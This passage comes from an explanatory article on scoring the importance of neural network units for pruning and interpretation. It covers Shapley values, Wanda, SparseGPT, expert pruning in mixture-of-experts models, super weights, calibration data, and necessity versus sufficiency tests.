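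| Delete Q and raise P's weight to 3.5 | 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 | 3.5 × 4 = 14 | 0.05 |
| Delete P and raise Q's weight to 3.5 | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 3.5 × 3.9 = 13.65 | 0.30 |

Merging makes the error 39 times smaller than deletion alone. The error also depends on which unit is removed, because removing the one with the larger outgoing weight multiplies any mismatch by more.

The saliency has the same weakness as other scores based on raw weights. If Q's incoming weights were 2 and 4, its activation would always be twice P's, so P could replace it perfectly, but the saliency would be 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 instead of 0. For ReLU units, Srinivas and Babu avoid this by scaling every unit's incoming weights to length 1 and moving the factor to the outgoing weight. Here, Q is equivalent to a unit with incoming weights of 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, so P's outgoing weight should rise to 4 when Q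 is removed.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with a layer of 500 neurons, which started at 99.06% accuracy:

| Neurons removed | Smallest weights | Random | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.63% | 97.81% | 98.98% |
| 420 | 96.50% | 91.37% | 98.35% |
| 470 | 62.06% | 69.82% | 94.18% |

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing which neurons to remove from the effect of the merging step. In a spam classifier with 20 hidden units, Srinivas and Babu found that their method failed completely without merging. So the score finds units that another unit can replace, but removing them without merging can still do harm. In a larger image classifier with 60.9 million weights, merging removed 21.3 million of them and lowered accuracy from 57.84% to 55.6%.

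Comparing weights can also miss duplicates that comparing outputs would find. For example, if two inputs are always equal, a unit that uses only the first and a unit that uses only the second can have the same output despite having completely different weights.

### Filters near the middle of a layer

In *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration*, He, Liu and colleagues (2018) look for filters that the rest of the layer can replace, instead of testing pairs. They argue that pruning by norm works only if the norms vary widely and the smallest are close to zero. In the last convolutional layer of a trained ResNet-18, most norms were between 0.8 and 1.0, so there was no group of obviously negligible filters.

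Their alternative treats each filter as a point whose coordinates are its weights. The geometric median is the point x with the smallest total distance to all the filters F₁, F₂ and so on:

geometric median = the x that minimises Σⱼ ‖x − Fⱼ‖

Yang He and colleagues argue that if a filter is near the geometric median of the filters in its layer, the others share most of its information. Finding the exact median is slow, so they add up each filter's distances to the others in its layer and prune the filters with the lowest totals.

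However, a filter can be near the middle without having a duplicate. Suppose a layer has five filters with two weights each: two at (4, 1), two at (−4, 1) and one at (0, 1). The middle filter's total distance to the others is 16, while each of the others has a total of 20, so pruning by this score removes the only filter without a copy. The middle filter's weights are the average of the other two kinds, but its output after a ReLU is not always the average of their outputs. On an input of (1, 0), it outputs 0, while the other two kinds output 4 and 0, which average 2.

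The experiments suggest that the remaining filters can take over, but only with retraining. When He and colleagues used the median score to prune a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.58% to 80.38%, compared with 77.45% for pruning by norm. After retraining, accuracy was 94.00% with the median score and 93.28% with the norm. On ImageNet, with about the same saving in computation, the median score beat a norm-based method by 0.68 points on ResNet-18 and 0.42 on ResNet-50, but did 0.04 points worse on ResNet-34. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference* (2020) also reports slightly better accuracy with the median score than with magnitude after the same retraining.

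Vadera and Ameen conclude that the method loses about as much accuracy as its rivals but saves more computation. On ResNet-50, one version saved 53.5%, against 36.7% to 44% for three rivals. But that version also lost more accuracy than two of those rivals did, 1.32 points against 0.84 and 0.89.

### Training filters to overlap less

Lubana and colleagues try to make single-filter scores add up by changing the network before pruning it. They retrain it with a penalty that pushes the filters in each layer towards being orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and every pair has a dot product of 0. (To get the dot product, multiply the matching weights and add the results.)

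In the VGG-13 test, the summed scores then stayed highly correlated with the measured change in loss, even for large groups. The mathematical argument for this is weaker than the experimental evidence. Filters with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthonormal, but if their gradients are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), both effects are still 0.3 and the term 2e₁e₂ is still 0.18. Filters with a dot product of 0 can also give similar outputs when their inputs are correlated.

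A ResNet-34 trained with the penalty reached 54.1% accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet after 80% of its filters were removed, while the best of five other methods reached 52.7%. Better importance scores can't fully explain the penalty's benefits, because in another test VGG-13 with a quarter of its filters removed reached 71.2%, about five points more than the unpruned original. The penalty probably also improved training, as Lubana and colleagues intended. In MobileNet-V1, a network designed to have little redundancy, the advantage mostly disappeared at high levels of pruning.

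### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, one of the scores computed for the four-unit network, offers a way to credit overlapping parts without first finding out which ones overlap. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set S are working. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = the average of V(S with i) − V(S) over every order in which the parts could be added

where S contains the parts added before i.

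Suppose a classifier has three parts, B, C and D, and its accuracy is zero without them. D always adds 40 points of accuracy. B and C are duplicates, so either adds 60 points, but having both adds no more than having one. If the parts are added one at a time, whichever of B and C comes first is credited with 60 points and the other with 0, so each averages 30 over all possible orders.

| | B | C | D |
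|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when only this part is removed | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Removal accounts for only 40 of the 100 points, and the Shapley values account for all of them.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing V that has four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the performance with all parts minus the performance with none.
- **Symmetry:** two parts get the same value if swapping one for the other never changes the performance.
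- **Null part:** a part gets 0 if adding it never changes the performance.
- **Additivity:** if the performance measure is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The proof breaks V into simple games, each of which gives 1 point if every member of a given set is present and 0 otherwise. In the example, V is 40 times the game for D, plus 60 times the game for B, plus 60 times the game for C, minus 60 times the game for B and C together. The last term prevents double counting. In each game, the null property gives no credit to anything outside the set, and the symmetry property divides the point equally among the set's members. By additivity, B's total credit is the sum of its shares, 60 − 60/2 = 30. Every performance measure can be broken down this way, so the four properties allow only one way to divide the credit.

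### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the Shapley value to the filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. It has 17,216 filters, so the number of possible subsets has 5,183 digits. That is too many to test, so researchers usually estimate the values by sampling. They draw a random order, remove the filters one at a time in that order, record the drop in performance at each step, and average each filter's drops over many orders.

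Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts. They stopped each order once the network was performing very badly and counted all later contributions as 0. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples to 8.7%, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.988 with the ranking from full sampling. Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

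Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values, by replacing each filter's output with its mean, lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing about 60 filters chosen by conductance did as much damage as removing 30 chosen by Shapley value. This comparison favours the Shapley value because it measures the effect of removal on accuracy, whereas conductance explains changes in the output for single inputs.

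The sign of the value can also be useful. In a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou computed each filter's value for accuracy on a balanced set of faces, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

### From 200 neurons to 256 experts

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* uses the same kind of sampling to study how networks spread work among their units. The researchers trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons: ten with an L1 penalty on the weights, ten with an L2 penalty and ten with no penalty. They scored every neuron by its Shapley value for accuracy, setting removed neurons to 0, and then deleted groups of neurons.

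| Neurons removed | With a penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 with the highest values | Accuracy falls to chance level | Accuracy falls to about 50% |
| The 160 with the lowest values | No change | Slight fall |

The penalised networks therefore relied on a fifth of their neurons for essentially all of their performance. The other networks relied on more of their neurons, so losing the most important ones harmed them less.

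To measure this spread, the researchers square each neuron's contribution, convert the squares to shares of their total, and divide the entropy of the shares by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if only one neuron contributes and 1 if all contribute equally. This value was higher without a penalty at every network size, and higher for the digit 9 than for the simpler digit 1. The measure can't distinguish many neurons doing different things from many copies of the same neuron, because both give equal shares.

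The same experiments found the weak link, mentioned earlier, between weight size and contribution in small networks without a penalty. With up to about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum the task needs, the correlation was close to zero. One explanation the researchers offer is that such a network needs every neuron, so the size of a neuron's weights indicates little about its contribution, while in larger networks a few neurons can come to dominate and acquire large weights.

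The largest test used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers, or 256 in total. It uses two experts per layer for each token. The researchers scored the experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

One expert in the first layer stood out. Removing it lowered average accuracy on these tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, but removing all seven of the others in that layer made little difference. The researchers then ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the ranking on school maths problems, where the full model was right about 65% of the time:

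| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest one | Slight rise |
| The lowest 5 | Falls by 4% on average |
| The lowest 70 | Falls by 14% |
| One of the highest | Falls by about as much as for the lowest 70 |
| The highest 40 | Falls to zero |

The ranking clearly carries over from plain arithmetic to word problems. The researchers take the small loss from removing 70 experts as a sign of redundancy, but an expert can also be dispensable because it has nothing to do with maths. To demonstrate redundancy, they would have to show that other experts can do what the removed ones did. They acknowledge that individual contributions can't be used to detect overlap between units.

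A third experiment gives better evidence of substitution. For a network that generates faces, the researchers calculated a separate Shapley value for the effect of each of its 1,987 filters on every pixel, then grouped the filters with similar effects. When they removed a group that produced teeth, the remaining filters produced realistic smiles with closed lips. When they removed a group for brown hair, the remaining filters produced blond hair. But the remaining filters could not replace the eyes when the researchers removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, and a dark patch appeared where the eyes should have been.

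### What Shapley values leave open

The four properties make the Shapley value unique only once V is chosen. Choosing V includes choosing the replacement value, which was the mean in the Inception-v3 study and zero in the study of digit classifiers. In the four-unit network, using the mean instead of zero would lower A's Shapley value from 3.33 to 0.

A filter's importance also depends on which outcome is measured. Besides scoring Inception's filters by their contribution to accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou scored them by how much they helped an attacker who alters images to cause a chosen mistake, minus their contribution to normal accuracy. The rank correlation between these scores and the scores for accuracy alone was only 0.3.

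A Shapley value also averages over networks that nobody would use. Removing about 10% of Inception's filters at random breaks it, so in a typical removal order, roughly 90% of the steps remove a filter from a network that no longer works. Counting those contributions as 0 saves time, but the values then depend almost entirely on how filters behave while up to about 1,700 others are missing. An engineer who wants to delete one filter from a working network needs to know how much damage that deletion would do. In the three-part example, deleting B does no damage, although its Shapley value is 30.

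Duplicates cause a further problem because they split the credit. B and C share a job worth 60 points, so each gets 30 and ranks below D, whose job is worth 40. With a third copy, each would get 20. Deleting the two lowest-ranked of the original three parts removes B and C and loses 60 points, the same mistake that removal scores lead to. Recomputing the values after deleting B prevents this, because C's value then rises to 60.

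To find overlap, researchers have to test parts together:

overlap = damage from removing both − damage from removing one − damage from removing the other

The overlap is 60 for B and C, 0 for B and D, and negative for two units that cancel each other. Mixtral has 32,640 pairs of experts, so testing every pair takes far more runs than testing each expert once. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If B had two copies instead of one, removing any two of the three would do no damage, so every pair would have an overlap of 0.

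## Choosing a score to compress a model

Removal scores and Shapley values would take far too many runs for every weight in a language model, so engineers who compress these models usually rely on scores that need only one pass over a small sample of text. The score is also only one of six decisions:

1. What to remove: single weights, units, layers or experts.
2. Which calibration data (the sample of inputs) to compute the score on.
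3. Which score to use.
4. Which parts to rank against one another, such as those in one layer or in the whole model.
5. Whether to remove everything in one step or in several.
6. How to repair the model afterwards.

### What to remove

The first decision is what to remove, which depends on what the engineer wants to save. As in other networks, removing single weights usually keeps the most accuracy, while removing whole units or layers gives the most reliable speed-up. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can process faster. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that 2:4 sparsity made the matrix multiplications in the language model LLaMA-65B about 1.6 times as fast. The whole of LLaMA-7B ran only 1.24 times as fast, with the time falling from 312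 to 251 milliseconds.

Removing experts mainly saves memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 30.5 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Removing half of its experts reduces the memory it needs to little more than half, but it still runs eight experts per layer for each token, so computation hardly changes.

### Wanda: weight times input

Sun and colleagues proposed Wanda, a score for single weights that takes their inputs into account:

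score = |w| × ‖x‖

Wanda scores each weight by |w|·‖x‖, where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of its input values over all the calibration tokens. Suppose one weight is 0.2 and its input has a norm of 8, while another is 1.0 and its input has a norm of 0.5. Their scores are 1.6 and 0.5, so Wanda removes the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one first.

Wanda multiplies the two numbers because deleting a weight changes the unit's weighted sum by w × x on each token. The squares of these changes add up to w²‖x‖², which is the square of the score. In the example, this sum is 2.56 for the small weight and 0.25 for the large one. Wanda therefore ranks weights by the exact error that deleting each one alone would cause in the layer's output, with the other weights left unchanged. This is Optimal Brain Damage with the layer's output error in place of the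 model's loss.

The correction matters in language models because their inputs vary widely in size. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that, in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few channels carry values roughly 100 times larger than usual.

### Which weights to compare

A score ranks weights, but the engineer still has to decide which weights to rank against each other. *S³* (Ghriss, 2026) treats this as a separate choice from what to remove, and calls each group of parts ranked together a scope. In 2:4 sparsity, for example, each scope is four neighbouring weights.

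Sun and colleagues tested several scopes by removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning.

| Score | Compared within a layer | Compared within each output | Compared within each input |
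|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT's score, without repair | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

The last column is the same for every score because weights that share an input also share its norm, so only their magnitudes determine their ranking. This change of scope closes more than four fifths of the gap between magnitude pruning's 17.29 and Wanda's best result. Comparing two scores at different scopes can therefore make an improvement due to the scope look like one due to the score.

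Wanda compares the weights that feed the same output and removes an equal share from each group. Sun and colleagues found no similar advantage for this grouping in image classifiers, so it isn't a general rule. Ranking weights across the whole model can remove more from layers where removal does less harm. But it requires scores that are comparable between layers, and it can remove every weight in a layer, as SNIP did.

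### SparseGPT and repair during pruning

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, uses the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon on one layer at a time. It works through a layer as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Multiply and add up every pair of inputs over the tokens to get the layer's Hessian, H, add a small constant to its diagonal, and invert it.
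3. Take the first 128 inputs and score each of their weights by w² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where j is the weight's input. Mark the lowest-scoring weights.
4. Delete the marked weights from left to right. After each deletion, adjust the weights further to the right to make up for it.
5. Repeat with the next 128 inputs, using the adjusted weights.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the constant is 0, the score in step 3 is the square of Wanda's. The two methods differ when inputs are correlated. For example, if two inputs are always equal, adjusting one weight can make up for removing the other, so SparseGPT gives both weights a score close to 0, while Wanda's scores don't depend on the correlation.

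SparseGPT's extra computation took 1,353 seconds for LLaMA-65B, compared with 5.6 seconds for Wanda. Both methods prune the layers in order and pass each pruned layer's outputs to the next, so the scores for later layers account for earlier deletions even though the method makes only a single pass through the model.

In *Thanos*, Ilin and Richtarik (2025) compared the methods using the same calibration data and tests. Their method, Thanos, uses Wanda's score to choose which weights to delete, but it also adjusts the remaining weights, calculating the adjustment for several deletions together. The table shows perplexity, with the value before pruning in brackets.

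| Model | Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Thanos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B (6.14) | 50%, anywhere | 205.47 | 9.83 | 9.36 | 9.32 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 2,401.32 | 24.15 | 16.17 | 16.06 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 30%, in whole columns | Not given | 167.57 | 82.19 | 64.43 |
| LLaMA-3 70B (2.85) | 50%, anywhere | 19.62 | 5.82 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 20.99 | 9.22 | 9.44 | 9.52 |
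| LLaMA-3 70B | 30%, in whole columns | Not given | 36.47 | 36.75 | 23.75 |

Wanda nearly matches the slower methods when it can remove weights anywhere, but it does clearly worse on the smaller model with the 2:4 pattern. Thanos uses the same score and the same groups of four for that pattern, so its advantage must come mainly from the repair. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Wanda gave the best 2:4 result, without any repair.

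Sun and colleagues also tried adding a repair step to Wanda on LLaMA-7B. It made no useful difference with half the weights removed, but it lowered perplexity from 11.53 to 10.89 with the 2:4 pattern and from 84.50 to 29.65 with 70% of the weights removed. A perplexity of 29.65 is still far too high for a useful model. Repair helps most when the pattern or the number of weights removed forces the method to delete important ones.

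Another method derived from Optimal Brain Surgeon scores and repairs whole blocks of weights. Ghriss reports that it beat SparseGPT by 16% to 20% in four pruning patterns, measured by how well the pruned layers reproduce their original outputs. The gain in the model's answers could be smaller.

An engineer should also compare the pruned model with an existing smaller one. In Ilin and Richtarik's tests, the unpruned LLaMA-3 8B averaged 65.63% on seven sets of questions. LLaMA-3 70B pruned to the 2:4 pattern averaged 64.61% with SparseGPT and 62.84% with Wanda, even though it still had more than four times as many nonzero weights as the 8B model. When SparseGPT removed half the weights without a pattern, the larger model stayed ahead, at 69.17%.

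### Repair by further training

The calculations above adjust weights without training the model. With more time, an engineer can keep the deleted weights at zero and train the rest. Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of training on LLaMA-7B after pruning it with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, which had lowered its average accuracy from 59.99% to 48.53%. LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, raised accuracy to 54.46% after twelve hours on one graphics processor. Training all the remaining weights instead raised it to 56.19% after three days on four processors.

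After fine-tuning with LoRA, the 2:4 model scored slightly above the 54.21% that LLaMA-7B reached when Wanda removed half its weights without a pattern and without fine-tuning. So an engineer who can do some training may get better results from fine-tuning a model pruned in a pattern the hardware handles well than from pruning without a pattern and skipping fine-tuning.

Another option is distillation, where the pruned model learns to imitate the original's outputs. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines it with structured pruning to make a smaller model for Polish. Training may not repair all the damage, though. According to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), pruned models tend to get stuck repeating words or phrases, and simple fine-tuning restores some of their knowledge but doesn't stop the repetition. Changing a few likely tokens at the start of a loop often prevents it, which suggests that the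 model can still write normally if it avoids the loop.

### Scores for layers

A common way to score a layer is to measure how little it changes its input, which is the idea behind the pruning method ShortGPT. If h is the model's running total before the layer and h′ the total after it, the score is

1 − average cosine similarity of h and h′

A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream gets a score near 0, so the engineer removes it first. Computing the score takes only a forward pass, and the engineer can compare scores directly across layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

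However, a small change can carry essential information. Suppose the total is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the totals before and after is 0.995, so the score is only 0.005. But if a later layer uses only the second number, everything it uses came from this layer. The score also ignores changes in length, so a layer that doubled the total without changing its direction would score 0.

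Removing layers can become costly quickly. *PIP* (2025), which prunes in several rounds, gives these perplexities for two models in the OPT family:

| Model | Before pruning | First cut | Second cut | Third cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.91 | 20.40 (12.5% removed) | 38.72 (20.8%) | 98.86 (29.2%) |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.17 | 15.64 (12.5%) | 19.77 (21.9%) | 35.25 (31.2%) |

The largest cut reduced OPT-6.7B's time per token from 45.2 to 31.9 milliseconds. That is a bigger speed-up than LLaMA-7B got from 2:4 sparsity, but the cut also greatly increased perplexity.

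How much pruning harms a model depends on what the model is for. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes pruning language models and then training them to turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Removing 30% to 50% of the layers did little harm, because such a model doesn't have to write anything and can form a useful representation of a text before the deepest layers. The number of remaining parameters predicted the final training loss better than the share of layers kept did, and performance fell sharply when about 1 billion parameters remained.

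### Scores for experts

In a model with experts, a small component called the router scores all the experts in a layer for each token. The model runs the few with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by a number called its gate value, and adds the results. The simplest importance score for an expert is how often the router picks it. Another is the size of its outputs.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, combine the gate value with the size of the output:

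score = average of (gate value × norm of the expert's output)

REAP's average covers only the tokens for which the model uses the expert. Suppose expert P handles 1,000 tokens with a gate value of 0.1 and an output norm of 2, while expert Q handles ten tokens with a gate value of 0.6 and a norm of 5. P scores 0.2 and Q scores 3, so REAP keeps Q over P, although P contributes more in total (200 against 30). The score therefore protects specialists, which handle few tokens but contribute a lot to each. An engineer who cares only about average performance on the calibration data might prefer the total.

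Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts in each layer without further training. They compared REAP with the two simpler scores and with HC-SMoE, a method that merges similar experts instead of deleting them. They calibrated on data from the field they were testing. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model and task | Original | Frequency | Output size | REAP | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
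| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, maths | 88.2 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, multiple choice | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 56.4 |

REAP did best at coding, but counting tokens worked slightly better for maths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With only a quarter of that model's experts removed, all three pruning scores gave between 55.1% and 55.4% on coding. The choice of score mattered far more in Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removing a quarter of its experts by token count lowered its coding result from 63.1% to 28.4%, while REAP left it at 64.0%.

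Merging experts did best on multiple-choice questions but badly on most tasks where the model has to write. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging takes away some of the router's control. Before two experts are merged, the router can use mostly one for one token and mostly the other for the next. Afterwards, it can only use a fixed mixture of the two.

All these scores rank experts one at a time, so pruning by them can remove two experts that could each have stood in for the other. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead choose the experts to keep as a set. One of their methods represents each expert by its average output and builds the set one expert at a time. At each step, it adds the expert that most improves how well combinations of the chosen experts' averages can reproduce the averages of all the experts, giving more weight to experts the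 router favours. They report better average results than the methods they compared against when keeping either 75% or 50% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

This approach addresses redundancy directly, but an average output describes an expert only roughly. Two experts can have the same average and respond differently to every token. Even if a combination of other experts could reproduce a removed one, the router might not produce that combination, since it can't give an expert a negative gate value.

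### Weights that a model cannot lose

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight in LLaMA-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. When they kept this weight, which they call a super weight, and removed the 7,000 largest other weights instead, accuracy fell only to 69.22%.

The super weight is in an early layer, in the matrix that produces the layer's output. It multiplies an unusually large input to create a massive activation, a value that can be thousands of times larger than those around it. Later layers add to the running total without erasing this value, so it remains through the rest of the model, with the same position and size whatever the prompt.

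Removing the super weight makes the model assign more probability to words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the most likely word without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring only the massive activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects accuracy in other ways.

Yu and colleagues find super weights with a single prompt. They look for a layer where both the input and the output of this matrix spike. The input spike's position gives the weight's column, and the output spike's position gives its row. They set that weight to zero and repeat until the massive activations are mostly gone. The models they examined had at most six super weights.

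Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had listed, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights instead, which had no effect. This shows only that the largest weights in those models aren't super weights. It doesn't show that some models lack the weakness, as they suggest in their abstract, because they didn't look for spikes in those models.

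The main scores differ in how well they would catch a super weight:

- Magnitude can't single it out, because other weights are larger. But magnitude pruning removes small weights first, so it would normally keep this one.
- Wanda should rank it very high. The L2 norm is sensitive to rare spikes: if an input is 1 on 2,047 tokens and 1,000 on one, its norm is about 1,001, against 45 without the spike. A plain average would rise only from 1 to about 1.5.
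- Derivative scores may miss it. Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly, so the model's performance seems to be almost flat around the actual value, even though it collapses at zero.

A weight whose removal badly damages a model isn't necessarily a good one to retrain. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, about chance level. Training 4,096 random weights from the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.18%.

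Some experts are just as critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing random experts raised it only to 8.71. The three super experts create the model's massive activations. Without them, the model loses its attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about.

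Su and colleagues identify super experts by their largest output on any token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three highest values were 744, 540 and 430, and the next was 63.5. The same experts stood out on web text, maths and code. Pruning by frequency ignores the size of an expert's output, so it could easily remove a super expert, which might explain why it did so much damage to Kimi-K2. REAP includes the size, but averaging over many ordinary tokens could hide a rare large output, so it is safer to check the largest outputs separately.

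### What the calibration data leaves out

Wanda and SparseGPT commonly use 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. With a single passage, Wanda pruned half of LLaMA-7B's weights and reached a perplexity of 7.66, compared with 7.26 with 128 passages. SparseGPT is more sensitive to small samples, probably because it has to estimate how every pair of inputs varies together.

The kind of calibration text matters more than the amount. When Lasby and colleagues used C4 instead of code to choose which experts to remove, the pruned models became much worse at coding, and several scored 0%. On multiple-choice questions, C4 gave slightly better results than code. Calibrating on a mixture of fields gave lower scores in each field than calibrating on data from that field alone.

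Wanda's score for a weight depends on the text used for calibration. Suppose a weight used mainly for Polish has a value of 0.5, and its input has a norm of 0.2 on English text and 12 on Polish text. Its score is 6 if the engineer calibrates in Polish but only 0.1 in English, which makes the weight look useless. Weights that a model uses for rare facts or for refusing harmful requests could also look useless, because a general sample of web text may contain few examples of either.

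### How an average hides damage

An average score can miss serious damage, even when the test uses the right kind of data. For example, when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit from AlexNet, the network's overall accuracy didn't reveal the damage to a few classes.

A rise in perplexity is a poor guide to which abilities a pruned model keeps. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, is an extreme example. When Su and colleagues removed ten of its 15,677 experts, its perplexity rose by 56%, from 3.33 to 5.18, and its average score on hard maths, science and programming problems fell from 75.64% to 1.81%. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-3 8B with Wanda raised its perplexity by a similar amount, 60%, but lowered its average accuracy only from 65.63% to 59.48%. The two models were tested on different tasks.

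Perplexity and multiple-choice tests measure the probabilities a model gives to text that someone else wrote, so they can miss errors that build up when the model generates its own text. Removing super weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. When Lasby and colleagues merged half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the resulting model had the best multiple-choice average of all their half-size versions, but its creative writing score was 0.8%, compared with 81.1% for the original.

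Testing a compressed model only on the task used for calibration is risky. Removing half of Kimi-K2's experts with REAP lowered its coding score only slightly, from 63.1% to 62.4%, but its score on using software tools over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration data included examples of tool use.

A method's average over several models can hide a failure in one of them. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity close to the original for most models. But Wanda raised the perplexity of Falcon 7B from 19.93 to 85.68, and the researchers left that model out of the rest of their study.

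## Choosing a score to explain a model

A unit can be essential to one explanation and irrelevant to another, so the choice of score has to depend on the question. Suppose a language model is given "The secretaries near the cars" and assigns a higher probability to "have" than to "has" as the next word. Someone might ask why it did so here, what makes the model match verbs to their subjects in general, or where it represents whether a subject is singular or plural. Each question needs its own score and its own contrast input, which is the input to compare with the original.

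| Question | Score | Contrast input | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Conductance, or activation patching on one prompt | The same prompt with one detail changed | The unit accounts for part of the difference between these two outputs |
| What produces this behaviour? | Removal or patching over many prompts | A matched prompt for each one, which calls for a different answer | The behaviour depends on the unit, on prompts like these |
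| Where is this information held? | How well the unit's activation predicts the information | Prompts that differ in that information and in little else | An observer could read the information from the unit |

To explain a single output for the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", comparing it with "The secretary near the cars" gives high scores to units that respond to the number of the subject. Changing "cars" to "car" instead tests whether the nearer noun affected the verb. Units that only make a verb more likely as the next word will score close to zero in both comparisons, because they contribute equally in all the prompts. A high conductance doesn't mean that the answer would change without the unit, since other units may compensate.

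The prompts used to score units for a behaviour have to include all the cases the explanation is meant to cover. For example, a unit that scores highly on simple sentences may do nothing when a relative clause separates the subject from its verb.

A score meant to locate information can pick out a unit that tracks something else. If the plural sentences in the sample are longer, a unit that responds to length will seem to encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Even with well-matched sentences, predicting the subject's number accurately from a unit doesn't show that the model uses that unit, as with the aeroplane unit described earlier. To test whether it does, researchers can run the model on the plural prompt, replace the unit's activation with the one it had on the singular prompt, and see whether the verb changes.

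### Necessity and sufficiency

Saying that a behaviour depends on a part of the model can mean that the part is necessary or that it is sufficient. A part is necessary if removing it from the intact model breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if, after all the candidate parts have been replaced, restoring it alone brings the behaviour back.

These tests can give different results even with only two units. Suppose units A and B both output 1 on the input of interest and 0 on the contrast input. In the OR case, the network's output is min(A + B, 1), which is 1 if either unit outputs 1. In the AND case, it is max(A + B − 1, 0), which is 1 only if both do.

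| | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both units on | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output when A is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when A alone is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who only removes units would conclude that neither unit matters in the OR case, because A is sufficient there but not necessary. Someone who only restores units would conclude the same about the AND case, where A is necessary but not sufficient.

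The Shapley value doesn't resolve the disagreement, because with two parts it is the average of the two tests and gives A the same score in both cases. Conductance also gives A the same score in both, because A and B rise together and the output responds during only half of the path. Both scores divide the credit fairly but don't show whether either unit is enough alone or both are needed.

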